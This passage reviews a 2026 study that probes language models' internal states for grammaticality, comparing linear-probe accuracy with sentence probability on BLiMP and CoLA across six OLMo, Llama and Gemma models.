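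Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether language models' internal states separate grammar from probability. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged each one by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the model's vector for the last token to distinguish the originals from the damaged versions. They tested six next-token models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

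The probe never trained on the test sentences. For unrelated sentences, the result is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing therefore gives 50 per cent, as it does for minimal pairs. The table shows results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. CoLA is a collection of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
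|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, minimal pairs | 75% | 88% |
| BLiMP, unrelated sentences | 58% | 79% |
| CoLA, unrelated sentences | 62–65% | 79–81% |

The probe did better than probability on these tests with all six models, though its lead on minimal pairs was only about a point with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. With every model, however, probability did better on ellipsis and on reflexives such as "themselves", while the probe did better on negative polarity items.

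When both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, such as an actor winning a battle rather than an award, the probe was less accurate than sentence probability. It therefore seems to respond more to grammar than to whether an event makes sense. Its scores correlated weakly to moderately with sentence probability, from 0.09 to 0.47. A second probe partly recovered sentence probability from the same internal states, with an R² of 0.51 to 0.73, so those states contain information about both grammar and probability.

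This is evidence of knowledge that the output does not show clearly, but the mismatch differs from the one in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, where the model gave wrong answers although part of the network could produce the right ones. A language model that gives an odd but grammatical sentence a low probability is doing what its objective requires, so it would be a mistake to treat that probability as a grammar score.

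Low scores on minimal pairs can also understate what can be read from a model's states. On negative polarity items, Gemma 2's probabilities were right for 71 per cent of the pairs and the probe for 91 per cent. But the probe had labelled examples, and Wang and colleagues did not change the internal states to test whether the model uses the distinction the probe found. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also favours probing, arguing that the organisation of sentence representations is stronger evidence of sensitivity to grammar than probabilities are.

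Wang and colleagues studied only fully trained models, so their results do not show when the distinction develops. Applying the same probe to training checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo would show whether the internal states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences before the probabilities do.
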